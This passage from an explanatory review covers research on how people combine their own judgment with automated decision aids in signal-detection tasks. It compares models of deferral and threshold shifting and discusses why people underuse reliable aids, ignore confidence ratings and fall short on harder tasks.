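Bartlett and McCarley also compared how well four models fitted the individual answers. They used the deviance information criterion, which penalizes complicated models and gives better models lower scores. A version of random deferral in which each person could have their own deferral rate scored 2374, and the shifting threshold scored 2375. The better-judge model scored 2652 and the "orange if either thinks so" model 4120. A difference of three to seven points usually counts as considerable evidence, so the last two models fitted clearly worse than the first two, but the difference between the first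 two was too small to favor either.

The deferral model fit this well only if people's rates were spread evenly from never deferring to always deferring, with no cluster near 93%. Bartlett and McCarley find it implausible that people would have no common tendency. They prefer the shifting-threshold model, in which nearly everyone makes the same mistake of shifting too little. They also cite "sluggish beta", the well-known tendency of people in detection tasks to adjust their thresholds too little when the odds or payoffs change.

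The plausibility argument seems fairly weak. People with opaque aids and uncheckable alarms also differ a great deal, with some following nearly every answer and others very few. The even spread may partly result from how the researchers set up the model, which allowed deferral rates to spread evenly or cluster around one value, but not to cluster at both ends of the range. The estimate was exactly at the model's limit, an even spread. If some participants almost always deferred and others almost never did, the model could not have represented them properly.

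A better test would check whether operators overrule the aid more often when their own evidence is strong, which is the one prediction on which the two models clearly differ. An operator with a shifting threshold does, while one who defers at random is just as likely to defer when the dots are obviously orange as when she can hardly tell.

*Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which participants judged from noisy numerical readings whether a signal was present. The task was easier for some groups because their average readings with and without a signal were further apart. The researchers compared three models of how people use an aid's answer. In the first, people shift their threshold for reporting a signal depending on the aid's answer. In the second, they defer to the aid on some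 trials. In the third, they choose at random on each trial which of these two strategies to use. The third model fitted the data best.

A mixture of the two simple strategies would explain why neither beat the other in the dot task. But the mixture includes both strategies as special cases, so some of its advantage could come from being more flexible. If people do mix the strategies this way, they make two opposite mistakes. They give their own evidence no weight on trials where they defer to the aid, and too much weight on the other trials, where they don't shift their threshold far enough. The second mistake is usually more harmful when the aid is as good as the one in the dot task, because always following that aid leads to only about 16 more errors per 1,000 trials than using the best shifting threshold.

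Researchers can also use response times to test whether people use both sources on the same trial. In *Do people use all information when making decisions with an automated aid?* (Kneeland and Houpt, 2021), participants made rapid judgments of length with help from a reliable but imperfect aid. Their response times suggested that they consulted only one source on each trial. Across all trials, though, both the aid and the lines influenced their answers, so the researchers suggest that people may alternate between the two. This fits the deferral half of the mixture. Paying people for good performance or letting them see the aid fail during training did not lead them to consult both sources. But people who have to answer quickly have a good reason to stop at the first source, so the result may not apply to the dot task, where participants could look at the image for as long as they liked.

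Accuracy alone is less useful for telling the strategies apart. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) found that people in an air traffic control task made fewer errors with the aid than without it when its answer was correct, and more when it was wrong. Both random deferral and a shifting threshold lead to this result.

### Unused confidence ratings

Showing a rating beside the aid's answer made no clear difference to performance on the dot task, although it should have made the task much easier. The aid raised d′ by 0.07 more in the second experiment, which had no ratings, than in the first (95% interval −0.27 to 0.41). The ratings may still have helped modestly, but participants performed well below what they could have achieved with the colours alone.

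Participants knew that a high rating was better than a low one, but not what any particular rating meant. The way the aid generated its evidence implies that its chance of being right was about 65% at a rating of 0.2, 82% at 0.5, and 99.8% at 2.14. Ratings below 0.5 appeared on only 14% of trials but accounted for two-thirds of the aid's errors.

Bartlett and McCarley suggest a simple rule for disagreements that needs no averaging. The operator sides with the aid when its rating is high and overrules it when the rating is low. With a cut-off of 0.5, an operator who is right on 84% of trials alone would be right on about 95.6%, compared with 93.3% for the aid alone and 96.4% for optimal weighting. She would have to learn a good cut-off from feedback, but she wouldn't need to know d′ or the statistics of her own impressions. The difficulty of the mathematics therefore probably doesn't explain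 why participants reached only 90% rather than 95.6%.

The researchers suspect that participants ignored the ratings to save effort. Another possibility was that a bare number like 2.14 meant too little to them. Bartlett and McCarley tested this second explanation in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, which Bartlett (2018) summarizes in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*. Across three experiments with the same dot task, the aid presented its judgments as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios, verbal descriptions, or words arranged in space. Participants still used the aid very inefficiently in every format, so an obscure scale is probably not the main problem.

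People seem to combine their own judgment with another person's better than with an aid's. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reports that people using an aid with a d′ of 3 were substantially less efficient than pairs of people working together. One reason could be that two people are often about equally good at a task, so treating a partner as an equal does little harm. But someone who treats an aid that is 93% accurate as an equal will overrule it far too often.

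The dot task may overstate how well people use aids at work. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) found that people searching images of luggage fell much further short of the best possible performance than people in the earlier abstract tasks did.

### Better aids, less efficient use

All three dot experiments used an aid that was right 93% of the time. A later experiment, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2020), gave people an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved their sensitivity. Yet people came close to the best performance possible with the 60% aid and fell far short of the best possible with the other two.

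A weak aid deserves little weight, and as Bartlett notes in her thesis, the best strategy with an aid that carries almost no information is to ignore it. Someone who gives every aid too little weight will therefore look efficient when the aid is poor. The table shows this for an operator who is right on 84.1% of trials alone and sees only the aid's answer, without a rating. The percentages are calculated from the models and are not the participants' results.

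| Aid's reliability | Ignoring the aid | Best shifting threshold | Random deferral at the aid's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84.1% | 84.6% | 69.7% |
| 85% | 84.1% | 90.7% | 84.9% |
| 96% | 84.1% | 96.6% | 95.5% |

She would lose half a percentage point by ignoring an aid that is 60% accurate, but 12.5 points by ignoring one that is 96% accurate. People's near-optimal performance with the weak aid therefore does not show that they understood how to use it.

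The 60% condition is also strong evidence against the idea that people defer to the aid at random, at a rate equal to its reliability. An operator who deferred to this aid on 60% of trials would replace many of her own correct judgments with wrong ones, which would lower her accuracy from about 84% to 70% and her d′ by roughly half. Participants with the 60% aid performed near the optimum, so they must have deferred much less often or used the aid in some other way.

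This limits Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 suggestion that designers could use random deferral to predict roughly how well people will perform with a new aid, even if nobody defers at random. The prediction worked for an aid that was correct 93% of the time and clearly better than its users. For an aid worse than its users, the same method would predict serious harm, but the experiment found almost none.

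### Harder tasks

An operator should also rely on an aid more when her task is harder. The formula for the best threshold divides by her d′, so the threshold should move further as her evidence gets weaker. She should overrule a 93% aid only when her own impression favours the other colour by at least 14 to 1, which will almost never happen when she can barely tell blue from orange.

Suppose a task is so hard that an operator working alone is right on only 69% of trials, a d′ of 1. If she moved her threshold by 0.57 standard deviations in response to an aid that is right on 93% of trials, she would be right on about 83%, though she could reach 93% by using the aid optimally. An operator with a d′ of 2 who moved her threshold by the same amount would fall only about 2.5 percentage points short of her best possible accuracy.

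*Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction with 127 people. Different groups had easier or harder versions of a detection task and more or less reliable aids. All the groups did worse with the aid than they could have. They fell furthest below the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, and the loss of accuracy was substantial. The researchers conclude that people don't increase their reliance enough when an aid improves or a task gets harder. Because the experiment varied reliability and difficulty separately, the effect of a harder task cannot be due to a worse aid.

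Outside the laboratory, a problem that is hard for a person is often hard for the aid too. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied this in a simulated ship, where an aid recommended which way to turn to avoid a collision. They expected people to depend on the aid more when the problem was hard, but in their second experiment people complied less on the harder problems. The researchers attribute this to the aid's lower reliability on those problems and a resulting loss of trust. Some drop in compliance may have been sensible, because the aid's advice was worse. But an operator's own judgment also gets worse on hard problems, so whether to follow the aid depends on whether it is still more accurate than the operator.

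Pharmer and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the same kind of task, in which the aid was right 87% of the time and people followed it 71% of the time. If people had deferred at random at a rate matching the aid's reliability, they would have agreed with it at least 87% of the time. They followed 89% of recommendations to turn right, which the usual rules for ships favour, but only 63% of recommendations to turn left. They seem to have trusted the familiar rule over the aid when the two conflicted, and the ships passed much closer together as a result.

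In the first of their new experiments, Pharmer and colleagues had the aid take the rules into account and told participants that it did. Participants complied more and performed better than in the earlier experiment. In the second new experiment, half of the participants also saw a confidence score for each recommendation, which brought no benefit. Explaining what the aid takes into account may help where a confidence score does not, because it gives people a reason to think that the recommendation already allows for their objection. But the researchers compared the results with those of the earlier experiment and had also changed the aid's method, so better advice could account for some of the improvement.
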